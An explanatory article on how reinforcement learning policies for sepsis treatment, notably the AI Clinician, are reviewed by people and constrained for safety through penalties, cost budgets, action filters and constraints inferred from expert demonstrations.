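# Human Review of Reinforcement Learning Policies and the Interpretability of Learned Safety Constraints

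## Learned policies, safety constraints and the points where people can step in

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program uses the results of many decisions to learn a rule, called a policy, for making the next one. The method first became known through board games and video games, but it also suits medicine, where doctors make a series of decisions and often learn only weeks later whether they chose well. A policy that sets drug doses can injure people, so someone has to check it before a hospital starts using it and while it runs. Part of that work concerns safety constraints, the limits on what a policy may do. Many of the worked examples involve a single disease, sepsis, and one system built to treat it.

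### One patient, one decision every four hours

Sepsis is organ failure caused by an infection. Besides antibiotics, intensive care staff give patients intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs such as norepinephrine that raise blood pressure. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) describes fluids and vasopressors as standard treatment, but how much of each a particular patient needs is an open question.

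In an invented example, a 66-year-old woman has pneumonia. At noon her mean arterial pressure (the average pressure in her arteries over a heartbeat) is 58 mmHg, below the usual target of 65, and she is passing little urine. Her doctor orders 500 mL of fluid and no vasopressor. At four o'clock her pressure has reached only 61, so the doctor cuts the fluid and starts a low dose of norepinephrine. At eight the doctor will have to choose again.

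In reinforcement learning, the *state* is her condition at noon as far as the chart records it: age, earlier illnesses, vital signs and laboratory results. The *action* is the pair of doses for the next four hours. The *reward* is a number that scores how things went, and can be as crude as +100 if she survives, −100 if she dies and zero at every earlier step. The *policy* assigns an action to each state. Liu, See and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, compare it to a clinical protocol that takes more of the individual patient's details into account. They note that it can be a table that lists an action for every state, or a neural network that computes the action from the patient's data. A doctor can look up the action for a given state in the table, but a network contains no such list to consult.

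*Value* is the total reward to expect from here on. For an action *a* in state *s*, it is

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + γ V(s′)]

where the sum runs over every state s′ that could come next, T is the probability of reaching it, R is the reward on arrival, and V is the value of carrying on from there under the same policy. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 100 that lies eighteen steps (three days) ahead counts for about 83 now. Leave the discount aside and values translate directly into survival: an action with an 80% chance of survival is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60. Learning means estimating these numbers and then choosing, in each state, the action with the highest one.

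### Learning from records

Nobody can let a program try random norepinephrine doses on the woman with pneumonia, the way they can let one make bad moves while it learns the board game Go. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* explains that researchers in this field therefore usually use offline reinforcement learning, in which the program learns from a fixed set of past decisions and outcomes without trying anything on real patients. Historical data is also attractive because intensive care units record an enormous amount of it, while Liu and colleagues cite a finding that only 9% of treatment recommendations in intensive care rest on randomised trials.

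The drawback is that the records show only what followed the doses doctors gave, not what would have followed different ones. The way doctors chose their actions is called the *behaviour policy*. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, identifies two consequences. A learned policy may recommend rare actions in situations where the data contain the least evidence about them. The sickest patients also get different treatment for reasons that the record captures only in part. Suppose the doctor starts norepinephrine early because the woman's skin looks mottled, and the chart has no field for that. If she dies, the program counts her death as evidence against early norepinephrine without accounting for the mottled skin.

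### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt to learn sepsis treatment this way is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They developed it on 17,083 intensive care admissions with sepsis from MIMIC-III, an open collection of records from a Boston teaching hospital, and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other units from a second American database. For each patient they extracted 48 variables, divided up to 72 hours of treatment into four-hour steps, and averaged or summed the measurements within each step. They left out patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, because the program would have learned from those choices as if the doctors were still trying to prolong life.

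A clustering algorithm then sorted the four-hour snapshots into 750 groups of similar patients, and each group became one state. Two further states represented death and discharge. Everyone in a group gets the same recommendation, regardless of their other differences. How a patient reached her current group also has no effect on the model's predictions.

The team defined 25 actions by combining five dose levels of one drug with five of the other. For each drug, one level was no dose, and the other four were bands holding equal shares of the doses that doctors had given.

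| Level | Vasopressor (µg per kg per minute, as norepinephrine) | Intravenous fluid (mL per 4 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none |
| 2 | up to 0.08 | 1–50 |
| 3 | 0.08–0.22 | 50–180 |
| 4 | 0.22–0.45 | 180–530 |
| 5 | above 0.45 | above 530 |

The noon order for the woman with pneumonia would be fluid level 4 with vasopressor level 1. Each level is a range of doses, and the system suggests the median dose in the range the policy picks.

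The reward was the crude one described above, +100 for a patient alive 90 days after admission and −100 for a death, with no intermediate rewards. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues defended that choice the next year in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They argued that improving short-term numbers such as blood pressure or urine output can worsen long-term survival, and that doctors often make this mistake by giving too much fluid. They conceded that a four-hour time step is coarse and called it a compromise between the data available and the need to follow sudden changes. Other groups have mostly kept the four-hour step, although Sun, in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, got the best overall performance and stability with steps of one or two hours. Shorter steps give reviewers more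 decisions to check, since three days of treatment contain 18 decisions at four-hour steps and 72 at hourly ones.

The team built 500 versions of the model from different groupings of the patients and kept the one with the best lower bound on its estimated value. The selection did not take into account whether an intensive care doctor would recognise the 750 groups. So although the AI Clinician is a table that anyone could print, each row describes an average over dozens of measurements and has no clinical name.

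In 2018, Komorowski and colleagues put the median value of the learned policy at 84.5 on the test data, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' actual treatment. They used off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well a new policy would do from data that a different one produced. The learned policy favoured less fluid and more vasopressor. It would have recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while patients had received them 17% of the time. Mortality was lowest where the doses given matched the doses suggested, but *Precision medicine in sepsis* points out that this association does not show that following the model improves outcomes. The doses may match most often for the patients who are easiest to treat.

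The publicity went further. Imperial BRC (2018), the research centre behind the project, quoted Aldo Faisal, one of the senior authors, as saying that the system had seen nearly 100,000 patients and had "the life time experience of 8 doctors", counting roughly 15,000 patients per career. But about 79,000 of those patients were test cases. The policy learned from 13,666 admissions, slightly fewer than he counted for one doctor's career. A trade article, *'AI Clinician' can aid doctors in treating sepsis patients*, reported that the system had matched or beaten the doctors' decision 98% of the time. Patient records cannot establish that directly, because they contain no outcomes for doses that patients did not receive.

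Komorowski and colleagues, who developed the system, were more careful in 2019. They called it a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready" for closed-loop use, in which a machine acts without a person in between.

### Written constraints and learned ones

A reward that counts only survival does not directly penalize dangerous care along the way. If the policy let the woman's pressure stay at 50 for eight hours, it would lose points only if the records linked such neglect to later deaths among patients the clustering had grouped with her. Safety constraints are one way to address this. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) describes them as limits on an agent's possible actions that make hazardous decisions less likely.

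Experts can write such a limit down. For example, Festor and colleagues, who later retrained the AI Clinician with safety penalties, class it as unsafe to give no vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour to a patient with low blood pressure, such as a mean arterial pressure under 55. They acknowledge that no clear threshold for low blood pressure exists. But the rule states its threshold explicitly, so a doctor can dispute it, and a nurse with the chart can tell whether an order breaks the rule.

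How the system applies the rule matters as much as its wording. A *penalty* subtracts points from the reward when the policy breaks the constraint. An *action filter* sits outside the policy and removes or replaces the forbidden action before anyone carries it out. Zhao warns against expressing hard clinical exclusions only as large negative rewards, because an optimised policy can still break them when the expected gain outweighs the penalty. On the AI Clinician's scale, survival and death lie 200 points apart, so a penalty of 20 points equals a ten-percentage-point change in the probability of survival (again leaving the discount aside). If the model estimates, rightly or wrongly, that a forbidden dose improves survival by twelve percentage points, the policy will choose it despite the penalty.

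The alternative to writing a constraint is to infer it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines the task as working out, from demonstrations, the implicit constraints that experts follow. This is appealing in medicine, where experienced staff avoid many things that no guideline mentions. If doctors consistently avoid an action that appears to offer a high reward, the algorithm infers that a constraint forbids it. The result is commonly a *cost function*, which scores how far an action or state violates the constraint.

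A learned cost function is much harder to read than a written rule. Suppose it assigns a cost of 0.7 to giving a patient 600 mL of fluid. That cost may depend on forty measurements at once, so no single threshold explains it, and a small change in the patient's kidney function might alter it. The cost also comes without a reason. Doctors may have avoided 600 mL because that much fluid would have flooded the lungs of similar patients, or because the ward stocked 500 mL bags. Either way, 600 mL doses would be missing from the records, but only the first reason concerns safety. A reviewer therefore has to work out what the function forbids, which is mostly clear from a written rule, and then decide whether the prohibition is justified.

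The two kinds can also mix. The AI Clinician's developers dropped every transition between states that occurred fewer than five times in the training data, to keep the policy close to what doctors commonly do. Anyone can understand that rule in one reading, but finding out what it rules out for a particular group of patients requires going back to the counts. The rule is also looser than it sounds, because it still let the policy recommend actions that doctors seldom took. Komorowski and colleagues reported in 2019 that more than 5% of doctors' decisions matched the recommended action in 513 of the 750 states, which means that at most 5% did in the other 237.

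### Where people can step in

People can intervene before release, at each decision, and afterwards through logs.

Before release, reviewers can inspect the policy, test it on old records and run it silently on new patients. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* summarises the plan for the AI Clinician's first British study, which began with simulation and then a "shadow mode" in two hospital trusts, where the system would produce recommendations that the doctors on duty did not receive. Reviewers have time at this stage, and their mistakes do not yet affect patients. Most systems do not get past it. *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit* reviewed 1,263 studies of artificial intelligence in intensive care, of which 25 had reached clinical integration.

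A clinician can *override* the system at each decision by rejecting or changing what it proposes. The plan for the next study, listed on ClinicalTrials.Veeva as *AI Clinician XP2*, is to run the system in real time on bedside computers in four intensive care units. According to the trial listing at MedPath, doctors will say whether the suggested dose looks appropriate, too high or too low, whether they will change their prescription because of it, and whether they would intervene if the system were about to give the dose automatically. The last question describes a different job, because a distracted doctor who does nothing would let the automatic dose through, whereas with a system that only advises, the patient would stay on the existing prescription.

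After treatment, a hospital can study the logs. Zhao advises monitoring which actions the policy recommends, how patients fare overall and in subgroups, how often staff override the system and whether the quality of the incoming data has changed; a material shift should lead to a review or a return to the earlier arrangement. Studying the logs comes too late to help a patient who has already had the wrong dose, but it can reveal patterns that no one at a single bedside could see, provided the log records both the policy's recommendation and the dose the patient received.

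Anyone who validates such a system has to check both whether a reviewer can tell what the policy will do and whether a reviewer can stop it in time. These are separate checks, because a team might understand every row of the table and still have no one available at four in the morning, while a doctor with a working stop button may not know when to press it. In 2018, the AI Clinician's developers called its decisions "clinically interpretable" based on an analysis of which variables mattered most across all patients. A year later, they agreed that the analysis explains nothing at the level of the individual patient, where doctors have to make their decisions.

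Hospitals want a learned policy because it might do better than current practice, which means it has to recommend something different in some cases. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes a "mysterious oracle dilemma" in which the advice may be better on average but occasionally wrong, and the user has no context to tell when it is wrong. Reviewers have to judge each unfamiliar dose, because blocking all of them would mean returning to ordinary care and approving all of them would provide no safeguard.

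## Turning clinical hazards into constraints

Some doses are dangerous enough that nobody should have to spot them at each bedside. A development team can deal with these in advance by listing the hazards with clinicians and turning each one into a condition that a computer can test. The team counts how often doctors and the policy meet each condition, chooses how to enforce the constraint, retrains the policy and counts again.

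In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) turned this kind of work into a general method for machine learning. The method produces a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to learned policies, with six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. A team that finds an unmet requirement goes back to an earlier stage. The verification team writes its own tests, which the developers do not see while building the policy.

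### Listing the hazards

*Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) began with a diagram of sepsis care, from screening to the nurse who gives the drugs. Two safety engineers, two machine learning engineers and an intensive care consultant worked through the diagram using guidewords (omission, commission, early, late, incorrect), a technique that came from the chemical industry. They identified six hazards for vasopressors: no drug, an unnecessary drug, the wrong drug, a wrong dose, a delay, and a sudden change between consecutive doses. They skipped "early" because research on starting vasopressors sooner was still under way.

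The team then worked backwards from each hazard to its causes. A sudden change of dose had 19 possible causes, of which only five lay in the design and training of the policy. The others included a nurse's calculation error, test results from the wrong patient, a doctor who accepts a sharp change because the system recommended it, and a kinked line, which a constraint on the policy would not address.

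### Four scenarios for sepsis

Festor and Komorowski recount in the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022) that Jia had noticed the AI Clinician had no hard-coded rules to stop it from making obviously dangerous decisions. The clinicians on the team could not define the right dose for a given patient, but they could agree that some doses were wrong. They chose extremes of underdosing and overdosing for both drugs, which Festor and colleagues turned into four scenarios. Two of the scenarios use central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a rough guide to how full the circulation is. All pressures are in mmHg.

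| Scenario | Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | Decision points with this condition | Unsafe decisions by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mean arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| B | Mean arterial pressure above 95 | Vasopressor above 0.65 µg per kg per minute | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C | Mean arterial pressure 55 or lower, central venous pressure 5 or lower | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
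| D | Mean arterial pressure 75 or higher, central venous pressure 15 or higher, more than 10 litres of accumulated fluid | More than 240 mL of fluid an hour | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

None of these rules applies to the woman with pneumonia, whose pressure was 58 at noon. At 54, scenario A would cover her.

Even rules this explicit leave room for interpretation, because the policy recommends dose levels and the rules refer to exact doses. Komorowski's *Machine Learning Approaches to Optimise the Management of Patients with Sepsis* (2019) gives the median of the AI Clinician's highest fluid level as 946 mL per four hours, or 236.5 mL an hour, which is just below the limit in scenario D. If a checker compared the suggested median with the limit, the policy could never break this rule. Festor and colleagues describe the limit as the maximum dose, so they probably counted the whole level as unsafe,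 but anyone who repeats the count first has to decide whether to do the same.

Across 984,269 decision points in the training data, clinicians made 21,489 unsafe decisions (2.2%), and the original AI Clinician would have made 20,079. Festor and colleagues then retrained it, subtracting 30 points from the reward whenever a recorded decision met one of the four scenarios. They found by trial and error that this penalty was just enough to change the policy. The retrained version would have made 18,929 unsafe decisions.

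The headline result is a 12% reduction in unsafe decisions compared with clinicians, but the policy had already achieved more than half of that reduction before developers added the penalty. Retraining with the penalty removed 1,150 unsafe recommendations, or 5.7% of the original number. Someone who hears that developers have retrained a policy "with safety constraints" should therefore ask how many unsafe recommendations it made before and after retraining.

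The 2.2% rate sounds low because its denominator is mostly decision points where doctors could not have broken any of the rules. When the pressure was below 55, doctors broke rule A more often than they followed it.

The published figures are not fully consistent. The four clinician counts add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the reported total. Some decisions may fall under two scenarios at once, or one of the numbers may be wrong. The total number of decision points also seems too high. With 17,083 admissions and at most eighteen four-hour steps each, the original data would yield at most about 307,000, so the team must have used shorter steps, more patients or repeated records. Neither problem changes the broad result, but both would make a recount harder.

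A larger uncertainty is whether the decisions were really unsafe. Because blood pressure has no agreed cut-offs, Festor and colleagues repeated their first comparison across a range of thresholds. The original AI Clinician made fewer unsafe decisions than doctors in scenarios A, B and D, while the difference in C was not statistically significant. The researchers acknowledge that some doctors probably broke the rules knowingly. After a brain haemorrhage, for example, a doctor may raise the patient's blood pressure to keep blood flowing through narrowed arteries. The data probably still included some dying patients whose doctors had stopped treating low blood pressure. The researchers also did not test whether patients fared worse after the decisions they labelled unsafe.

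The team trained models to predict when doctors broke the rules and measured how much each patient characteristic contributed to the predictions. In scenario A, doctors more often withheld treatment from patients with low organ-failure scores and low lactate (high lactate can mean that organs are getting too little blood). Festor and colleagues suggest the doctors tolerated low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well.

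### How much a 30-point penalty can stop

If patients who are fairly well usually survive low blood pressure without treatment, the records make not treating it look like a good choice, and the penalty has to outweigh that apparent benefit.

Survival and death are 200 points apart, so ignoring the discount, the 30-point penalty can cancel an estimated survival benefit of up to 15 percentage points. Suppose the woman's pressure is 53, and the model puts her chance of survival at 72% without treatment and 55% with a low dose of norepinephrine. These choices are worth 44 and 10 points. The penalty reduces the first to 14, which is still higher, so the policy would not treat her. If the model's estimate without treatment were 67%, that choice would be worth 34 − 30 = 4 points, and the policy would treat her. With a discount of 0.99 and an outcome three days away, the penalty can cancel a benefit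 of up to about 18 percentage points.

The penalty also applies at every decision, so its total depends on the time step. Sixteen hours of untreated low pressure lead to a total penalty of 120 points with four-hour steps and 480 with hourly ones. A report that gives the penalty without the step length is therefore incomplete.

Grouping may explain why so many unsafe recommendations remained, since each group gets a single dose while the scenarios depend on the individual's pressure. If one in five decision points in a group has a pressure below 55, the penalty for leaving the whole group untreated averages only 6 points, or 3 percentage points of survival. A penalty that small is unlikely to change the policy, which cannot treat only the patients who need it.

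Festor and colleagues argue that the penalty made the policy safer with little loss of performance. They estimated the constrained policy's median value at 90, compared with 99.5 for the original policy and 0 for clinicians, and they note that some drop was inevitable because the new reward includes the penalties. These estimates are doubtful. On a scale from −100 to +100, the original policy's 99.5 implies almost no deaths, and the clinicians' 0 implies that half the patients died, yet 81% of patients in the original Boston data lived for at least 90 days.

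### Sudden changes in vasopressor dose

A penalty achieved much more in an earlier study, *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Burden and colleagues, 2020), which examined the hazard of sudden dose changes. Norepinephrine leaves the blood within minutes, so stopping a high dose abruptly can make blood pressure collapse, and starting one abruptly can raise it dangerously or cause an irregular heartbeat. Doctors therefore adjust the dose gradually, but nothing makes a policy do the same if it selects doses using only the patient's current state.

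The team trained a neural network on the Boston data, with 25 dose combinations as in the AI Clinician. They then counted how many of 2,160 test patients would experience, at least once, the largest possible jump in vasopressor dose, from none to 0.786 µg per kg per minute or back.

| | Clinicians | Original policy | Modified policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with at least one such jump | 57 (2.6%) | 756 (35%) | 170 (7.9%) |
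| Share of time on vasopressors | 15% | 38% | 24% |
| Estimated discounted reward | 7.16 | 10.9 | 8.07 |

The modified policy came from two alterations. Jia and colleagues added the change from the previous vasopressor dose to the patient's state, and they added a term to the loss function, the measure of error that training tries to reduce:

λ₂ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)

Here λ₂ sets the strength of the penalty, which is zero for any change up to 0.75. The number of patients with a jump fell by 77.5%, while unsafe recommendations in the Festor study fell by 5.7%. The studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but the new input is a plausible reason for the larger fall, because a policy cannot learn to avoid sudden changes without access to the previous dose.

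The added input may even account for most of the effect. As printed, the penalty uses nothing from the network except which dose it ranks first. A small adjustment to the network usually doesn't change which dose that is, so the penalty gives ordinary gradient-based training no direction to follow. The team reported only the combined effect of the two changes.

The 0.75 threshold also misses some large dose changes. A jump from the second-lowest vasopressor level, which has a median of 0.04, to 0.786 is a change of 0.746. It passes the test by 0.004, although for the patient it is nearly the same as a jump that fails. Jia and colleagues found that the modified policy's doses were much smoother overall, so it probably did not make many such jumps. A reviewer should still ask how many changes fell just below the threshold.

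In the 2021 paper, Jia and colleagues required that sudden changes "shall be close to clinician practice", and concluded that the modified policy met this requirement. Using a slightly different count for clinicians, they compared 170 patients under the policy with 60 under clinicians. Readers could disagree about whether nearly three times as many is "close". A numerical limit set before the retraining would have made it clear whether the policy met the requirement.

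The safer policy also lost about three-quarters of its estimated advantage over clinicians. Making the policy safer may have made it less effective, or the advantage may never have existed, since the estimate relied partly on abrupt dosing, which the records contain for very few patients.

### A budget on expected cost

Instead of choosing a penalty and seeing how many violations remain, developers can choose how many violations to allow and let the algorithm find the penalty. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, formulate sepsis treatment this way. With a single constraint, the problem is to

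maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ d

where π is the policy, V_r its expected total reward, V_c its expected total cost, and d the budget. The cost might be 1 for every decision that meets scenario A. Yan and colleagues allow several costs, each with its own budget.

A standard way to solve such a problem is to combine both parts in one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = V_r(π) − λ × (V_c(π) − d)

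The multiplier λ, which cannot be negative, acts as a penalty per unit of cost. Training alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and updating λ itself:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (V_c(π) − d))

where η is a step size. Suppose the budget is 0.1 violations per patient, λ is 30, η is 20, and the current policy averages 0.25 violations. The new λ is 30 + 20 × 0.15 = 33. It keeps rising as long as the policy exceeds the budget and falls again once the policy is under it. If it rises without end, probably no policy can meet the budget with the states and actions available. That would have been useful to know in the AI Clinician's case, where grouping may have put a floor under the number of violations.

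When the method succeeds, it guarantees that the average cost stays within the budget. In offline learning, though, that average is an estimate, because developers have to predict from old records how often a new policy would break the rule. Yan and colleagues try to limit this problem with an additional budget on how often the policy leaves the states and actions that the data cover.

An average also gives little information about how violations are distributed. A budget of 0.1 per patient allows 100 violations among 1,000 patients, whether 100 people each spend one four-hour step with untreated low pressure or ten people each spend forty hours that way. Developers can give severe violations a higher cost, but at a cost of 20 each, the budget still permits five of them among 1,000 patients. Zhao likewise objects that a limit on expected cost may be insufficient when a rare violation is severe.

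The worked example by Imrie and colleagues shows how an average can mislead. They trained a simulated delivery vehicle that was supposed to spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones on any mission. It averaged 15.51 in 500 random trials, but 23.48 in 250 trials that started close to an obstacle. Even the lower average didn't establish compliance, because the limit applied to every mission and many could have gone well above 20. A hospital could be misled in the same way if it tested a sepsis policy mainly on patients who are not very sick.

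Keeping cost separate from reward lets reviewers see both numbers. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) simulates sepsis patients and reports treatment effectiveness and safety separately, with blood lactate as the safety measure. It also models patients continuously, so it can show a dangerous period between two measurements. For example, a count taken every four hours would miss blood pressure that collapsed at one o'clock and recovered by three.

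### An action filter

A filter blocks a forbidden dose regardless of the value the policy assigns to it. If the rule, the measurements and the software are correct, it blocks every forbidden action. Neither a penalty nor a budget guarantees this for every decision. The guarantee covers only the action, so a patient can still deteriorate on doses that break no rule.

The blocked action also needs a replacement. Suppose a patient with a pressure of 100 is on the highest vasopressor level, 0.786. Scenario B forbids leaving the dose there, and the rule on sudden changes forbids stopping it. Three levels remain, with medians of 0.27, 0.135 and 0.04. A filter could select the one with the highest estimated value, but the same estimates produced the forbidden recommendation. If the developers add the filter only after training, those estimates are also calculated as if the policy could take forbidden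 actions later. Excluding these actions during training as well avoids this inconsistency.

Imrie and colleagues suggest replacing a dangerous action with a predefined one known to be safe. This works for a delivery vehicle, which can usually stop. Stopping has no equivalent for a patient with a pressure of 50, because scenario A forbids doing nothing.

The AI Clinician's rule against rarely seen treatments was a hard exclusion too, and according to Komorowski it eliminated 1,410 of the 5,174 combinations of patient group and dose in the training data. The rule made sense because if a single very sick patient recovers after an unusual dose, the algorithm may learn that the dose leads quickly to discharge. But excluding rare treatments cannot remove a common hazard, such as leaving a pressure below 55 untreated, which doctors did more than half the time. An algorithm that inferred constraints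 from these doctors' behaviour would have the same problem.

### Penalties or hard exclusions

One argument for penalties is that the rules are imperfect. A pressure of 54 is not meaningfully different from one of 56, and a patient with a brain haemorrhage may need the high pressure that scenario B counts as a mistake. A penalty allows for exceptions if the policy can learn them from the data. It also affects the whole course of treatment, because the policy can learn to avoid situations where a violation becomes likely. Festor and colleagues add that developers can tune each penalty to balance performance against safety.

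The case for hard exclusions rests on Zhao's warning that a policy can accept a penalty when the estimated benefit is large enough. That estimate can be high because the patient is unusual or because the model is wrong, and the penalty is the same in both cases. A doctor also cannot tell from a penalty of 30 which violations will remain. A filter should allow no violations, so a single one in the logs proves that something has failed.

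The AI Clinician's history supports the second view, at least for extremes. The team set out to fix the absence of hard-coded rules and added a penalty, but the resulting policy still made 18,929 unsafe recommendations. That result is reasonable for a study of how rewards shape a policy, but the penalty did not fill the gap Jia had identified.

How strict a filter can be depends on what happens when it blocks a dose. If the system only advises, it can withhold the recommendation and show the reason, and the doctor can still give the dose. An overly strict rule then does little more than remove a suggestion, so all four scenarios could serve as hard exclusions despite their uncertain thresholds. If the system controls the pump, the same rule could prevent a patient with a brain haemorrhage from reaching the blood pressure she needs. The exclusions would then have to be narrower and allow for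 known exceptions, and a person would have to be available whenever the filter leaves no acceptable dose.

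## Inferring constraints from what experts do

The clinicians behind the four sepsis scenarios could agree only on extremes. Constraint inference is meant to recover the finer limits from records of what experts do.

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with two bridges. The lower bridge is the quickest way to a goal, but experts always take the upper one because there is a lion on the lower. A program trained in a simulator without the lion would take the lower bridge. But given the reward and examples of experts taking the longer route, it can infer that they have some reason to avoid the lower bridge, even without any information about the lion.

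The procedure goes as follows:

1. Choose a reward and assume that the experts pursue it as well as their hidden limits allow.
2. Train a policy to earn as much of that reward as it can, at first without constraints.
3. Find rewarding states or actions that the policy uses and the experts avoid.
4. Give them a higher cost and train the policy again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the policy behaves like the experts.

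Any mistake in the assumed reward can appear as a constraint. If the reward counts only survival but doctors also care about comfort, a painful treatment they avoid will look unsafe.

### The most likely constraint

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a statistical problem. They assume that experts usually, though not always, choose the more rewarding path:

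P(path | C) = exp(R(path)) / Z(C)

Here C is the set of constraints, R(path) is the total reward along a path, and Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over every path that C permits. Dividing by Z(C) makes the probabilities add up to 1. A path that breaks a constraint has probability zero. The likelihood of the records is the product of these probabilities over all recorded paths, and the algorithm searches for the C that maximizes this likelihood.

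The reward and the records stay fixed during the search, so any C that permits every recorded path affects the likelihood only through Z(C). The best C therefore rules out as much of a reward-seeker's likely behavior as possible while permitting everything the experts did.

A grid of six cells illustrates this. Walkers start in cell 1 and want to reach cell 3. They can move up, down, left or right, they lose one point with each step, and they never visit a cell twice.

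| 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 2 | 3 (goal) |

Ten experts all walk 1-4-5-6-3, although the route through cell 2 is half as long. The probability of each route depends on the constraint:

| Route | Reward | No constraint | Cell 2 forbidden | Step 1→2 forbidden | Steps 1→2 and 2→3 forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-2-3 | −2 | 71% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1-4-5-6-3 (experts) | −4 | 9.6% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
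| 1-2-5-6-3 | −4 | 9.6% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1-4-5-2-3 | −4 | 9.6% | 0 | 50% | 0 |

Without a constraint, the chance that ten walkers would all choose the experts' route is less than one in ten billion. Forbidding cell 2 raises it to 1, but so does forbidding the two steps, from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3, and so does forbidding every move that no expert made. We cannot tell from the records which explanation is right, however many more walkers take the same route.

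The difference would matter when treating patients. Suppose cell 2 stands for a high vasopressor dose, and cells 1 and 3 for none. If cell 2 is off limits, the dose itself is dangerous. If only the steps into and out of cell 2 are off limits, starting and stopping the dose abruptly is dangerous, but a patient in severe shock could still have the high dose if staff raised it gradually.

Scobee and Sastry note that with no limit on the candidates, the best answer is always to forbid everything the experts did not do. One remedy is to consider only a library of plausible constraints. Another is to penalise the number of constraints, and the survey by Liu and colleagues describes a parameter α that trades this number off against the likelihood. In the grid, the penalty would favour one forbidden cell over two forbidden steps, but only because one cell is simpler, which has no bearing on whether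 the high dose is dangerous.

Scobee and Sastry add constraints one at a time, each time choosing the one that rules out the most remaining probability, and stop when the next one barely improves the fit. They tried this on a simulated 9-by-9 grid with 100 demonstrations. The algorithm found several of the true constraints but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal lay to the right, so that move would rarely have appeared in the demonstrations even without the ban. They also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm located the obstacle but left out some of the squares the obstacle covered and added three that were free.

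This version also requires every demonstration to respect the constraint. Doctors rarely broke the rule against high vasopressor doses at high blood pressure (scenario B), but those few violations would stop the algorithm from learning the rule unless someone removed them first.

### Tasks that would separate the explanations

Giving the experts in the grid other start and goal cells could show whether they avoid cell 2 itself or only the direct step into it. If they go from cell 1 to cell 2 by the route 1-4-5-2, the cell is safe and the direct step is forbidden. If they go from cell 2 to cell 3 through cells 5 and 6, the step from 2 to 3 is also forbidden.

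*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) proves that a constraint can be identified exactly from experts doing different tasks, but the proof requires a distinct expert policy for every combination of state and action. Each policy must be optimal for its own reward, restricted by the constraint, and not a mixture of the others. For a table like the AI Clinician's, with 750 patient groups and 25 doses, that would mean 18,750 expert policies.

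Kim and colleagues consider exact recovery too ambitious and prove a weaker result. Given enough tasks like those the policy will later perform, training under the learned constraint gives results close to the experts' in both safety and reward, on average across tasks. They tested the approach by having a simulated four-legged robot learn the walls of a maze from experts who walked ten different routes. A network trained on one route predicted walls that did not exist and would have blocked more than half of the other tasks. Combining the outputs of ten separately trained networks also failed. A single network trained on all ten routes approximately recovered the walls.

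Hospitals have few natural equivalents of the ten routes, since doctors who treat sepsis mostly have the same goal. Treating patients with a brain haemorrhage comes closest, because their doctors may aim for a higher blood pressure. But Kim and colleagues assume that all tasks share the same constraint, and a pressure that is right for these patients may harm others.

### A neural network instead of a list

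Testing constraints one by one becomes impractical when a state consists of dozens of measurements. Anwar and colleagues therefore train a neural network, ζ(s, a), whose output lies between 0 and 1. A value near 1 means that action a is permitted in state s, and the cost is 1 − ζ. The score of a whole path is the product of the scores of its steps. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ in the direction

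mean over expert paths of ∇ log ζ(path) − mean over policy paths of ∇ log ζ(path)

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. The first term raises the score of what the experts did, and the second lowers the score of what the current policy does. Where the two behave alike, the terms cancel. An extra term pulls all scores towards 1, so that the network forbids as little as it can. The policy then trains again under the new costs, with a budget close to zero, and the cycle repeats.

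Multiplying the scores makes the method strict about long paths. If each of 18 steps scores 0.95, the path scores only 0.40. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) object that a single unfamiliar step can make an entire path look unsafe, which leads to very conservative behaviour.

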